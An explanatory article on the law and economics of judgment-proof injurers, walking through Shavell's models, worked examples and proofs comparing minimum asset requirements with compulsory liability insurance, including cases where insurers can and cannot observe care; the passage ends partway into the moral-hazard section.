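# Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance for Injurers Who Cannot Pay Full Damages

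## Injurers who cannot pay, and two ways to make them careful

In law and economics, a person or firm is judgment-proof if it could not pay in full the damages a court might order. Lawyers sometimes reserve the term for defendants who own nothing, but economists mostly follow *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) and apply it to anyone who could not pay the full amount. The threat of a lawsuit is one of the law's main tools for making people careful, and it has less effect on someone who could not pay the full damages.

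One remedy is a minimum asset requirement, which allows only those with assets worth at least a stated amount to carry on a dangerous activity. Another is compulsory liability insurance, which requires anyone who carries on the activity to first buy a policy that commits an insurer to pay damages on their behalf. American law imposes requirements of this general kind on drivers, firms that carry hazardous waste, builders and banks. Writers on AI policy have proposed both remedies for the companies that train the most capable AI models.

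Suppose a person owns $100,000 and wants to do something that has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm. The figures come from *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), which compares the two remedies in one model. The expected harm, the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, is $10,000. But the person can lose no more than $100,000, so their expected liability is only $1,000. If the activity is worth $3,000 to them, they will go ahead with it, even though it imposes an expected loss of $9,000 on others. They will also pass up cheap precautions. A device that cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.9% would prevent $1,000 of expected harm but reduce the person's expected liability by only $100, so they would not buy it if it cost more than that.

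Firms can also be unable to pay for all the harm they cause. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million that decides to build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses, partly because it could never pay that much. His other possible examples are nightclub fires, oil spills and drugs with bad side effects, which can use up even a large company's assets.

### Care, activity and who pays

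In this literature, an injurer is anyone whose activity may harm others. Care is whatever the injurer does to make harm less likely, measured by its cost. Under strict liability, the injurer must pay for the harm it causes whether or not it was careful. Under the negligence rule, it pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. As Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents*, negligence is the usual rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. The models here start from strict liability because it is simpler. Under it, an injurer with enough money pays damages exactly equal to the harm it causes.

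Most of them also assume risk neutrality. A risk-neutral person treats a 10% chance of losing $100,000 as exactly as bad as a certain loss of $10,000.

*Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002) uses an example to show what strict liability achieves when injurers can pay. An accident causes harm of 100, and the injurer chooses among three levels of care. The last column adds an injurer who owns only 50.

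| Care | Cost of care | Probability of accident | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Cost to an injurer with assets of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 8 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 10 |

Moderate care is best for society because it costs 3 and prevents 5 of expected harm, while high care costs another 3 and prevents only 2 more. An injurer who can pay the full 100 bears the same total costs as society, so it also chooses moderate care. An injurer with only 50 takes no care, because moderate care still costs 3 but saves it only 5% of 50, or 2.5. Moderate care is worthwhile only for injurers with more than 60.

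An injurer also decides whether to engage in the activity at all. An injurer with assets of 50 takes no care and will act for any gain above 7.5, though the activity then costs society 15. An injurer with assets of 80 takes moderate care, which is socially optimal, and expects to spend 3 on care and 8 on damages. It therefore acts for any gain above 11, though the cost to society is 13. Because an injurer can take the right level of care and still act too readily, the decisions about care and activity need separate treatment.

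### The basic model

The same reasoning works when care can take any value. These symbols keep their meaning throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | Care, measured by its cost; x* is the best level for society |
| p(x) | Probability of harm, which falls as care rises |
| h | Size of the harm |
| g | The injurer's gain from engaging in the activity |
| y | The injurer's assets, the wealth it could lose in a lawsuit |
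| m | Minimum asset requirement; m* is its best level |
| z | Insurance requirement: assets left after paying the premium, plus coverage, must reach z; z* is its best level |
| c | Coverage, the most the insurer pays after an accident |
| π | Premium, the price of that coverage |

Society wants the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)h, to be as small as possible. That means adding care until the last dollar of it prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or 1 = −p′(x)h, where p′(x) is the change in probability from a little more care. The injurer minimises something else:

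x + p(x) min(y, h).

The injurer pays min(y, h), the smaller of its assets and the harm, because it cannot pay more than it owns. When y is below h, the injurer adds care only until 1 = −p′(x)y. Since each further dollar of care reduces the probability of an accident by less than the one before, the injurer's chosen care, x(y), is below x*.

The injurer stops adding precautions too early, at the point where one more dollar of care would still prevent h/y dollars of expected harm. In the opening case, a person with $100,000 in assets who could cause $1,000,000 in harm stops when another dollar of care would still prevent ten dollars of expected harm to others. If the person had half the assets, it would prevent twenty.

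Injurers who cannot pay full damages also engage in the activity too readily. With the best possible care, the activity is worthwhile if g is at least x* + p(x*)h, but the injurer acts whenever g is at least x(y) + p(x(y))y. The injurer ignores p(x(y)) × (h − y), the probability of an accident times the part of the harm it could not pay for. As assets fall, the unpaid part grows, and so does the probability, because poorer injurers take less care. The injurers with the fewest assets are therefore the most dangerous and also the most willing to act. Still, some judgment-proof people gain enough from an activity to outweigh the harm they risk, even when they take too little care. Any rule that excludes people by wealth will exclude some of them.

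This basic result goes back to Summers (1983), in *The Case of the Disappearing Defendant*, who derived the loss of care for risk-neutral injurers without liability insurance. In 1986 Shavell added insurance and separated the decision to act from the decision to be careful. The term "disappearing defendant" now suggests a different problem, a defendant who is never brought to court, but for some years writers used it interchangeably with "judgment proof." Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005), in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, distinguished the two. A defendant who may escape suit expects to pay a fraction of any harm, large or small, while limited assets cap the payment and have no effect on harms below the cap. The two problems have the same effect in the basic model, but their effects differ once the assumptions change.

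Those assumptions are fairly restrictive. Care takes effort rather than money, so it does not use up assets, and it makes accidents less likely without reducing the harm they cause. The gain g is also nonmonetary, like the pleasure of driving to see a film, so it cannot go towards damages. The state can observe what people own but not how careful they are, so it cannot simply order the right precautions. The victims are also strangers to the injurer rather than customers. Customers who know that a product is risky pay less for it, which gives the seller a reason to take care that does not depend on lawsuits, and Shavell thinks financial requirements tend to do more harm than good in that case.

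Injurers need more assets to be induced to take care under strict liability than under negligence. Under the negligence rule, taking proper care removes liability altogether instead of just making it less likely. If the court in the worked example demands moderate care, injurers can spend 3 to avoid liability, or spend nothing and face a 15% chance of losing all their assets. Anyone with assets above 20 will therefore take care, compared with the 60 needed under strict liability. The drawback is that careful injurers pay nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they engage in the activity whenever they gain more than 3 from it, even though it costs society 13.

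Negligence may also lose its advantage in inducing care because, as Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out, a negligent injurer can often escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In the example, the injurer would then pay only for the extra 5% chance of an accident that its carelessness created, and the threshold would return to 60. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan also find that negligence can do worse than strict liability with other kinds of precaution. Shavell compares the remedies under strict liability and says that negligence would not change the character of his conclusions.

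### What each remedy changes

A minimum asset requirement bars anyone with assets below m from the activity, and it does not change how careful everyone else is or their reasons for acting. It excludes those who would have been least careful, but it also prevents some activity that was worthwhile, which is why the best level m* is lower than the harm.

An insurance requirement makes injurers pay in advance for harm they could not pay for afterwards. It requires that their assets after paying the premium, plus their coverage, be at least z (y − π + c ≥ z). Someone with $100,000 cannot pay $1,000,000 after an accident but can pay $10,000 before one. Shavell makes the same observation, with the same figures, about a tax equal to expected harm. Suppose the person in the opening case buys $500,000 of coverage from an insurer who charges exactly what it expects to pay out, which is $5,000. An accident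 would still take their remaining $95,000, and a 1% chance of that adds $950. The activity now has an expected cost to them of $5,950, up from $1,000, so someone who gains only $3,000 from it will give it up. The expected cost is still well below the $10,000 of expected harm, but it is much closer than before, even though the person is no richer.

Whether the same person also becomes more careful depends on whether the insurer can observe care. If it can, it will charge careful people less. Otherwise it will face moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Compulsory insurance may then leave injurers less careful than they were with only their own assets at stake. For example, if an insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains the people who run its reactor, the utility has less reason to train them well. Shavell noted in 1986 that the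 Soviet Union did not allow liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would weaken deterrence.

The state has other tools, including prison and safety regulation. Regulation can force an injurer to take precautions if the regulator knows which ones to require. But an injurer who follows every safety rule still does not bear the full cost of the expected harm that remains, so it will still engage in the risky activity too readily.

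Both requirements also help to compensate victims, and Shavell suspects that this is the main reason legislatures adopt them. He looks for their justification in incentives instead. Incentives are the main concern here too, because lawsuits are a costly way to compensate victims. According to a 2002 survey of the American system, victims received only 42% of what defendants paid.

### Why injurers would not insure unless they had to

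Although liability insurance closes much of the gap, the market mostly will not supply it without a law, because the people whose coverage would protect others gain little from it themselves.

Shavell gives the example of a person with $10,000 who faces a 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected cost is 10% of $10,000, or $1,000. Suppose the person buys $1,000 of coverage at a fair premium of $100. After an accident, the victims receive the insurer's $1,000 and the person's remaining $9,900, so the person still loses everything. The expected cost is now the $100 premium plus 10% of $9,900, or $1,090, which is $90 more than without insurance.

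In this example, each further dollar of coverage adds nine cents to the buyer's expected cost and gives the buyer no protection until coverage passes about $44,400, where the insurer's money and the buyer's own together exceed the harm. Full coverage costs $5,000, which equals the expected harm and is what society would want this person to pay, but it is five times the expected cost of going without insurance. A risk-neutral injurer whose assets are below the harm will therefore never buy insurance voluntarily, even at a fair price.

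Most people are not risk-neutral, and someone who dislikes risk may pay extra for certainty. Shavell showed that when the probability of harm is fixed, a risk-averse person still buys no insurance if their assets are below a critical level, and buys full coverage if their assets are above it. A person with $30,000 who insures against a liability of $100,000 spends 70% of the premium on losses they would never have borne, and this share is larger for poorer people. Partial coverage is never the best choice because a small policy protects none of the buyer's own assets, and once a policy is large enough to protect some of them, the buyer always gains by increasing it up to full coverage.

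Someone whose satisfaction from wealth rises with its square root is fairly averse to risk. Facing the same 10% chance of causing $50,000 of harm, they will insure in full if they own more than about $26,300 and go uninsured if they own less. When injurers can affect the risk and insurers cannot observe their care, the threshold is higher. Injurers above it buy only partial coverage, because full coverage would remove their reason to be careful and the premium would reflect that. Voluntary insurance therefore misses the injurers with the fewest assets, whose victims would recover least from a lawsuit.

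## What a minimum asset requirement achieves and whom it shuts out

Few laws impose a pure asset requirement, one that injurers can meet only with their own wealth. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* (Kim and Koh, 2019) cites a Florida hazardous waste statute that accepts cash, a trust fund, a letter of credit, insurance or a corporate guarantee. Most of the statutes Shavell examined in his 2005 article also let insurance make up for missing assets. Ordinary company law was even less strict. Shavell observed in 1986 that Delaware set no minimum capital for a new corporation and that Kentucky had abolished its $1,000 minimum.

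The pure rule is still worth studying because it works only by keeping people out, so studying it shows what exclusion alone can do. Economists had already studied capital rules for banks, often assuming that government deposit insurance costs a risky bank no more than a safe one. But Shavell knew of no earlier analysis of asset requirements as a general remedy for injurers who cannot pay.

### Welfare under the requirement

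In Shavell's model, people differ in their assets and in how much they gain from the activity. The state knows how gains and assets are distributed across the population, how large the harm would be, and how care affects its probability. It cannot observe any individual's gain or level of care. If it could observe gains, it could allow only people whose gain exceeded the harm they risked to take part. Instead, it has to use assets as a proxy.

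Shavell assumes that people's gains from an activity are independent of their assets, so we can't infer from a person's wealth how much they value the activity. Wealth is a useful proxy only because people with more to lose behave better.

For an entrant with assets y, call the entrant's own expected cost k(y) and the cost to society C(y):

k(y) = x(y) + p(x(y)) min(y, h)

C(y) = x(y) + p(x(y))h

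People enter if their gain is at least k(y), which for the judgment-proof is below C(y).

Now let f(g) describe how common each level of gain is, and w(y) how common each level of assets is. The average net benefit to society per person with assets y is

V(y) = ∫ [g − C(y)] f(g) dg, over all g from k(y) upwards.

Total welfare under a requirement of m is

S(m) = ∫ V(y) w(y) dy, over all y from m upwards.

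The term in square brackets is one entrant's gain minus everything their activity costs society. V(y) is the sum of this term over the people with assets y who choose to enter, with those who stay out counted as zero. S(m) is the sum of V(y) over asset levels, weighted by how many people are at each level. The sum for V(y) starts at k(y) because people enter only if the activity is worth it to them, and the sum for S(m) starts at m because the state bars anyone with assets below m from entering.

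The requirement m appears only as the starting point of that last sum, so the rule does not change how much care people take if they stay in the activity. A person with assets of 80 stands to lose 80 whether the state requires 0, 50 or 80.

### The people at the margin

Raising m slightly removes the people whose assets are exactly m. Welfare changes by −V(m)w(m), so the increase is worthwhile as long as V(m) is negative. Splitting V(m) at the point where a person's gain equals their cost to society shows what the state is trading off:

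−V(m) = ∫ [C(m) − g] f(g) dg, over g from k(m) to C(m)

  − ∫ [g − C(m)] f(g) dg, over g from C(m) upwards.

The top line is the benefit of excluding people who would have entered even though they gain less than they cost society. The bottom line is the loss from excluding people who gain more than they cost society, even allowing for their poor care. The state cannot tell the two groups apart, so it has to exclude both.

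Kim and Koh make the trade-off easier to use by comparing the average gain of the people who would enter at a given asset level with the cost that each of them imposes. They study a different kind of accident, in which care reduces the size of the harm, but the comparison works here too. The state should keep raising m while the average gain of the entrants that the next increase would remove is below C(m), and stop when the two are equal.

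The number of people at the margin, w(m), multiplies the benefit and the loss equally, so it doesn't affect the best level of the requirement. Two countries with the same activity and the same spread of gains should set the same requirement, even if one is much poorer and would shut out many more people.

### An example with numbers

In Shavell's example, an accident causes harm of 100, and care costs 2.49 and cuts the probability of an accident from 0.15 to 0.10. Suppose also that gains are spread evenly from 0 to 20, so that a quarter of people gain less than 5.

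Care costs 2.49 and prevents 5 of expected harm, so everyone who enters should take it. An entrant who takes care costs society 12.49, which is 2.49 for care plus 10 in expected harm. But a person with assets y saves only 0.05y by taking care, which covers the 2.49 only if y is at least 49.8. Entrants with less are careless, and each costs society 15.

A person with assets of 20 has an expected cost of 3 (15% of 20) and enters if the gain exceeds 3.

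- The 15% of them who gain less than 3 stay out.
- Another 60% gain between 3 and 15. They enter, although on average they gain 6 less than they cost society. Spread over everyone with assets of 20, that is a loss of 3.6 per head.
- The remaining 25% gain between 15 and 20. On average they gain 2.5 more than they cost, which adds 0.625 per head.

Free entry therefore loses 2.975 per head at this asset level. The same calculation at other levels gives the following figures, which are per head except in the second and third columns.

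| Assets | Enter if gain exceeds | Cost to society of each entrant | Lost on those who should stay out | Gained from those who should enter | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 | 5.625 | 0.625 | −5 |
| 20 | 3 | 15 | 3.6 | 0.625 | −2.975 |
| 40 | 6 | 15 | 2.025 | 0.625 | −1.4 |
| Just under 49.8 | 7.47 | 15 | 1.418 | 0.625 | −0.793 |
| 49.8 | 7.47 | 12.49 | 0.63 | 1.41 | 0.78 |
| 80 | 10.49 | 12.49 | 0.1 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
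| 100 | 12.49 | 12.49 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Every group with assets below 49.8 does more harm than good, and every other group does the opposite, so m* is 49.8. In Shavell's model, care rises smoothly with assets, and the best requirement is where the net benefit passes through zero. Here people either take care or do not, so the net benefit jumps from negative to positive at the asset level where they start taking care.

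The requirement still allows some bad decisions. People with assets of 80 enter for gains between 10.49 and 12.49, which are less than the cost they impose on society. The problem is worse closer to the threshold. At assets of 60, people enter for any gain above 8.49, and a fifth of them have gains between 8.49 and 12.49.

The requirement would also reduce the accident rate among those who engage in the activity, because it excludes people with few assets, who take less care. Suppose half the population has assets of 20 and half has 60. With free entry, about 13% of those who engage in the activity cause an accident. With a requirement of 49.8, only those with 60 can take part, and the figure is 10%. An observer could easily misread this drop as evidence that people had become more careful.

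### When to have a requirement at all

Shavell proved that m* is above zero exactly when the average gain across the population, E(g), is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care, p(0)h. In the example, the average gain is 10 and the expected harm without care is 15, so some requirement is desirable.

The proof starts with people who own nothing. They take no care and enter the activity however small their gain, so their average net benefit to society is E(g) − p(0)h. If this is negative, a small asset requirement raises welfare by keeping them out.

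As assets rise towards h, people take more care, so each entrant costs society less. People also have more to lose, so those who gain least from the activity drop out, and they should not have entered. Both changes raise V(y), so if people with no assets are worth admitting, every richer group is too, and no asset requirement is desirable. V(y) can therefore change from negative to positive only once, which is why a single cut-off is enough.

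The condition concerns the average gain, so free entry can be best even when many people enter who gain less than they cost. If gains in the example were spread evenly from 0 to 40, 37.5% of people with no assets would gain less than the 15 they cost and still enter. But the average gain would be 20, so excluding the whole group would lose more than it saved.

The best requirement is also very sensitive to the gains:

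| Highest gain | Average gain | Best requirement m* |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 6.5 | 94.9 |
| 16 | 8 | 64.9 |
| 20 | 10 | 49.8 |
| 25 | 12.5 | 33.3 |
| 30 or more | 15 or more | 0 |

Harm, care and probabilities are the same in every row. A regulator who believed the highest gain was 20 when it was 30 would exclude everyone with less than 49.8 in assets from an activity that should be open to all. The model assumes that the state knows the distribution of gains, though not any one person's gain. That is a strong assumption, particularly for a new activity whose benefits nobody has measured.

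### Why the requirement should be less than the harm

Shavell proved that requiring people to own enough to pay for the whole harm is always too strict, even though everyone who met the requirement would behave exactly as they should.

People who own at least h enter only when it is worthwhile, so excluding any of them is a pure loss and m* cannot be above h. It must be strictly below h, because lowering the requirement slightly from h does more good than harm. Some of the newly admitted people will enter when they should not. But they can pay for almost all the harm, so they make this mistake only if their gain is almost as large as their cost to society. There are few such people, and each does very little net damage. The other new entrants gain more than they cost society, in many cases much more, and a requirement of h would have kept them out.

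In the example, people who enter but should stay out cause a social loss of 0.1 per head at assets of 80, 0.025 at 90 and only 0.00025 at 99. The loss falls this quickly because halving the shortfall in assets halves both the number of mistaken entrants and the average loss each one causes. The benefit from those who should enter is 1.41 at all three asset levels. A minimum asset requirement of 100 would give up that benefit to prevent these much smaller losses.

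The result does not determine how far below the harm m* should be. When the highest gain is 13, m* is 94.9, nearly the whole harm. The proof also depends on care improving smoothly as assets approach h. Kim and Koh show that the result can fail when care reduces the size of the harm instead of its probability.

### Worthwhile activity that the rule prevents

Even the best requirement causes some loss, which is 0.625 in the example. A quarter of the people with assets of 20 gain more than 15 from the activity. Society would be better off if they went ahead, even though they take no care and could pay only a fifth of the harm. A requirement of 49.8 bars them along with everyone else who has assets of 20.

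This loss grows relative to the damage prevented as the excluded people get richer. When they have assets of 20, the requirement prevents 3.6 of net damage for every 0.625 of net benefit lost. When they have just under 49.8, it prevents only 1.418 for the same loss.

The net figures also don't show who gains and who loses. Without a requirement, people with assets of 20 would gain 7.225 per head from the activity, after allowing for what they might lose in a lawsuit, and their victims would bear 10.2 per head in uncompensated harm. Excluding these people removes both the gain and the harm, and the difference is the 2.975 in the table. Shavell's measure of welfare gives everyone's gains and losses equal weight. Someone who gave extra weight to the losses of people with few assets would set a lower requirement, unless the victims were poor as well.

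In 1986, before he modelled the problem, Shavell called an asset minimum "undiscriminating in whom it excludes". His example was a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses were only about $100,000, because an accident was unlikely. Anyone willing to pay about $100,000 to run the plant ought to be able to do so. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude some of these people, including some who might have taken fairly good care with much less at stake.

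The loss from a badly chosen requirement depends on how many people it affects. Suppose that assets in the running example range evenly from 0 to 100. Free entry then produces an average loss of 0.72 per person across the whole population, while a requirement of 49.8 produces an average gain of 0.60. A requirement of 100 shuts the activity down and gains nothing, which is better than free entry but forgoes the entire gain from the best requirement. The losses are smaller where firms can raise the missing capital instead of leaving.

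The figure of 0.625 also understates what the excluded people could contribute, because it assumes they don't take care. If those with assets of 20 took care, each entrant would cost society 12.49 instead of 15, and people with gains between those two figures would also be worth admitting. If only people with gains above 12.49 then entered, the group would be worth 1.41 per head, the same as people who can pay for all the harm they cause.

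An asset requirement cannot achieve this. But someone with assets of 20 could pay for the expected harm in advance. They would pay 15 if they took no care, or 10 if they were careful and could prove it.

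## Required insurance when the insurer can observe precautions

Under the usual insurance requirement, coverage plus the assets left after the premium must total at least z (y − π + c ≥ z), so anyone who already owns z needs no policy. A law could instead require a fixed amount of coverage regardless of assets. Shavell expected similar conclusions in that case, though the best amount would differ.

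Shavell assumes that insurers can see how careful each customer is and price their policies accordingly. He also assumes that insurers compete and have no administrative costs, so the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, π = p(x)c. The state still cannot observe care, a difference that is plausible if insurers have more expertise in monitoring it.

### What people below the requirement do

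Paying the premium reduces a person's assets, so they have to buy slightly more coverage than the gap between y and z. Each dollar of coverage pays a dollar after an accident but costs p beforehand, so they need coverage of (z − y)/(1 − p). In the running example, an accident causes harm of 100, and care cuts its probability from 15% to 10%. A careful person facing a requirement of 100 would buy the following coverage:

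| Assets | Coverage | Premium | Assets left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 88.89 | 8.89 | 11.11 |
| 50 | 55.56 | 5.56 | 44.44 |
| 80 | 22.22 | 2.22 | 77.78 |

Nobody buys more than this minimum, for the same reason that risk-neutral, judgment-proof injurers don't insure voluntarily. Shavell proved in the 2004 working paper that each extra dollar of coverage makes the buyer worse off until coverage plus remaining assets equals the harm, and makes no difference after that.

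After an accident, the victims therefore receive exactly z, partly from the insurer and partly from the injurer. The injurer's expected cost is care, plus the premium, plus the chance of losing whatever assets remain:

x + π + p(x)(y − π) = x + p(x)(y − π + c) = x + p(x)z.

The first step uses π = p(x)c. The result is the cost that an uninsured person with assets of z would face, so the insured person chooses the same care, x(z), and enters the activity at the same levels of gain. The insured person's own assets no longer affect either decision, as long as they are enough to pay the premium.

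For example, without insurance, care would save someone with assets of 20 only 1 (5% of 20), so they would not spend 2.49 on it. Under a requirement of 100, their premium would be 14.12 if they were careless and 8.89 if they were careful, a saving of 5.23. The lower premium would leave them with more to lose in an accident, which offsets 0.23 of this saving, so care would save them 5 in all, the same amount it saves society.

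Likewise, the person with $100,000 in the opening case would face an expected cost of $10,000, the full expected harm, if the law required $1,000,000 of coverage. The safety device they passed up would then save them $1,000 instead of $100.

A person who spends all their assets, y, on the premium gets coverage of y/p. To meet the requirement, they need assets of at least p(x(z))z, the premium for coverage of z. Anyone with less cannot engage in the activity, however much they would gain from it.

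### Full coverage in the running example

With z = 100, the premium for full coverage is 10 for people who take care and 15 for those who don't. Everyone with assets of at least 10 can therefore enter, but those with less than 15 must take care to do so. Everyone who enters takes care and bears an expected cost of 12.49, which equals the expected cost to society, so people enter only if they gain more than that. With gains spread evenly from 0 to 20, welfare is 1.41 per person in every group that can pay the premium.

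| Assets | Welfare per head, asset requirement of 49.8 | Welfare per head, insurance requirement of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 50 | 0.785 | 1.41 |
| 80 | 1.31 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The largest improvement is among people with assets between 10 and 49.8, all of whom the best asset requirement excludes from the activity. The insurance requirement leads them to take precautions and allows those who should take part to do so.

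People with assets of 50 already take care under the asset requirement, so insurance improves only their decision about whether to enter. Without insurance, they would enter for any gain above 7.49. Insurance raises their expected cost to 12.49, and those who still take part pay the extra 5, which goes to compensating victims.

If assets range evenly from 0 to 100, average welfare across the population is 1.27 with the insurance requirement, compared with 0.60 under the best asset requirement. Average welfare would be 1.41 if everyone behaved ideally and nobody were too poor to pay the premium.

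### Why the best insurance requirement always wins

Proposition 4 of Shavell's 2005 article generalizes this. When insurers can observe care, welfare is higher under the best insurance requirement, z*, than under the best pure asset requirement, m*. The proof shows that, starting from m*, some insurance requirement yields higher welfare. Since z* is at least as good as that requirement, it also yields higher welfare than m*.

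An insurance requirement, z′, excludes exactly the same people as the best asset requirement, m*, if its premium equals m*, so that p(x(z′))z′ = m*. If gains in the running example were spread evenly from 0 to 29 instead of 0 to 20, the best asset requirement would be 6.67. A careful person would pay a premium of 6.67 for coverage of 66.7, so z′ would be 66.7.

- People with assets below 6.67 are out under both rules. They either fail the asset test or cannot pay the premium.
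- People with assets between 6.67 and 66.7 may enter under both rules. Under the asset requirement they act on what they own, so those with less than 49.8 are careless. Under the insurance requirement they all act as if they owned 66.7, so they take care and are less ready to enter for a small gain. Among people with assets of 20, welfare rises from 0.90 to 4.51 per head.
- People with assets above 66.7 don't need insurance and behave identically under both rules.

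No group does worse under z′, and the middle group does better. The average net benefit from people with assets y, V(y), rises with y up to the harm. The insurance requirement replaces V(y) with V(z′) for everyone in the middle group, so the improvement is

∫ [V(z′) − V(y)] w(y) dy, over all y from m* to z′.

Every term in that sum is positive.

Sometimes no such z′ exists, because even full coverage costs less than m*. In the original running example, full coverage costs 10 and m* is 49.8. In such cases, we compare m* with the insurance requirement z = h. This requirement admits some people whom m* excludes, and they enter only when they should. People whose assets exceed m* but don't cover the whole harm also start to behave ideally, so welfare is again higher.

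Kim and Koh used the same device to reach a similar result for accidents in which care reduces the size of the harm. However, the proof depends on fair premiums. An insurer with administrative costs would have to charge more than the expected harm it covered, and the higher premium would keep out some people who could enter under the model and discourage others who should enter.

### Choosing the level

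Shavell shows in Proposition 3 that the optimal requirement, z*, is never above the harm and is above zero whenever the average gain is less than the expected harm without care, E(g) < p(0)h.

Requiring coverage above the harm, h, cannot help because everyone who can afford to meet a requirement of h already takes the right care and engages in the activity only when it is worthwhile. A higher requirement would only raise the premium and prevent more people from taking part.

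The condition that makes some asset requirement desirable is also sufficient, but not necessary, for some insurance requirement to be desirable. If gains ranged evenly from 0 to 40, no asset requirement would be desirable. But with assets spread evenly from 0 to 100, an insurance requirement of 100 would raise welfare from 7.77 to 8.51 per head, because it makes people more careful as well as keeping some of them out of the activity.

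The best requirement can be below the full harm because some people cannot pay the premium. In the running example, reducing z slightly from 100 admits people with assets just under 10, who each add nearly 1.41 to welfare. Others become slightly too willing to enter, but this excess entry reduces welfare very little at first, as with an asset requirement just below the harm. If assets are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the best requirement is about 96.8, which raises welfare only from 1.269 to 1.271 compared with a requirement of 100.

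The difference is larger when many people fall just short of the premium. Suppose half the population has assets of 8 and the other half has 50. A requirement of 100 excludes the first half because they cannot pay the premium, although more than a third of them would gain more than the 12.49 that a careful entrant costs society. A requirement of 80 lowers the premium to 8, which they can just pay. Everyone who enters still takes care, because any requirement above 49.8 makes care worthwhile. Lowering the requirement from 100 to 80 therefore raises welfare per head from 0.705 to 1.31.

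### When full coverage is worse than a low asset requirement

In Remark 1 of the article, Shavell points out that a law requiring coverage plus assets to equal the whole harm can do worse than the best pure asset requirement, even when insurers observe care perfectly. The appeal of such a law is that victims would always receive full compensation.

This doesn't contradict Proposition 4, which compares the best asset requirement with the best insurance requirement. The population with assets of 8 and 50 shows the difference, and the table gives its welfare per head for two ranges of gains.

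| Rule | Gains from 0 to 20 | Gains from 0 to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | −1.68 | 7.29 |
| Best asset requirement | 0.39 | 7.29 (no requirement) |
| Insurance requirement of 80 | 1.31 | 9.41 |
| Insurance requirement of 100 | 0.705 | 4.73 |

With gains up to 40, the best asset requirement is again none. Requiring full insurance coverage excludes half the population, and this loss outweighs the benefit of better behavior among the rest. Requiring coverage of 80 keeps everyone eligible and makes them careful, so it does better than either full coverage or no requirement.

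Shavell's own proof uses a more extreme case, in which nearly everyone has assets worth less than the premium for full coverage and would gain more from the activity than the full harm it could cause. Requiring full coverage then stops almost all of an activity that should go ahead.

The proof of Proposition 4 also implies that full coverage can do worse only if m* is below the premium for full coverage, since otherwise m* would already exclude everyone who cannot afford the premium. In the running example, m* would have to be below 10. If gains are evenly spread, this requires the highest gain to be above 28.5, which makes the average gain almost as large as the expected harm of a careless entrant. Full coverage is therefore likely to do worse mainly in activities valuable enough to need little or no screening by wealth.

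### Who can pay the premium

Earlier models gave a simpler answer. In his 1986 article, Shavell found that if insurers observe care, requiring full coverage leads injurers to take the right care and to engage in the activity only when they should. For example, a parent who had to pay for a teenager's coverage might postpone the child's driving unless there was a strong reason for the child to drive. The analysis assumed that injurers could always pay the premium. Shavell repeated the conclusion, with the same assumption, in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000).

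Peter Jost had made much the same case for full coverage in a 1996 article on limited liability. Faure (2006) summarises the argument in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance*. An insurer exposed to the full loss has reason to make its customers careful, and it can refuse to cover those who are not, so it becomes "de facto the licensor of the activity". Faure adds that the insurance market must be competitive and that insurers must be able to control moral hazard.

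Shavell attributed the difference between his 2005 result and these earlier ones to the premium. The earlier models did not include people too poor to pay it, so requiring full coverage excluded nobody who should take part in the activity.

A premium larger than a person's assets prevents a worthwhile activity only if the person cannot use the gains from the activity to pay it. Someone with $8,000 may value an activity at $20,000 and still be unable to pay a $10,000 premium, either because the gain is not money or because the money arrives only after the activity begins. A firm's gains are monetary, and if it can borrow against them, the premium will not stop it from doing anything worthwhile. Shavell concludes that full coverage is then desirable, as in the earlier models. A new firm with uncertain profits may find it harder to borrow, which would put it closer to the position of the person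 with $8,000.

Full coverage can also affect how much of an activity people choose, which the basic model treats only as a choice between entering and staying out. Shavell notes that drivers have a reason to drive less if their insurer charges by the mile, and firms that ship oil have a reason to ship less if theirs charges by the gallon. But premiums reflect only the harm that insurers expect to pay for. If victims often cannot identify the injurer or do not sue, people have too little reason to take care even with full coverage.

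The timing of the insurer's observation also matters. For injurers who can pay for the whole harm, Shavell argues that an insurer can wait until after an accident and refuse to pay if the customer was careless. The threat of refusal is much weaker against the judgment-proof. Suppose a person with assets of 20 pays the careful premium of 8.89 and then takes no care. An accident takes their remaining 11.11 whether or not the insurer pays, so their expected cost is 10.56, compared with 12.49 if they are careful. The refusal would hurt the victims, who would recover only 11.11. To make such a person careful, the insurer has to check precautions before the accident and charge more if they are missing.

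## Required insurance when the insurer cannot observe precautions

An insurer can check that a truck has a reversing alarm, but not whether the driver pays attention to the road. Shavell expected insurers to have the most difficulty observing precautions where safety depends on behavior rather than equipment. An insurer that cannot observe precautions cannot offer a lower premium to the customers who take them.

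In the 2005 model, insurers know each customer's assets and can work out how careful someone with those assets will choose to be once insured. The premium therefore still equals the expected payout (π = p(x)c), but customers cannot lower it by being more careful than the insurer expects.

### Two ways that coverage reduces care

Suppose a person with assets of $200,000 could be liable for $100,000. They would pay all of it without insurance, but only $20,000 with $80,000 of coverage. A precaution that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is therefore worth $1,000 to them if uninsured and $200 if insured. This is ordinary moral hazard, which arises because the insurer pays a loss that the customer would otherwise have paid.

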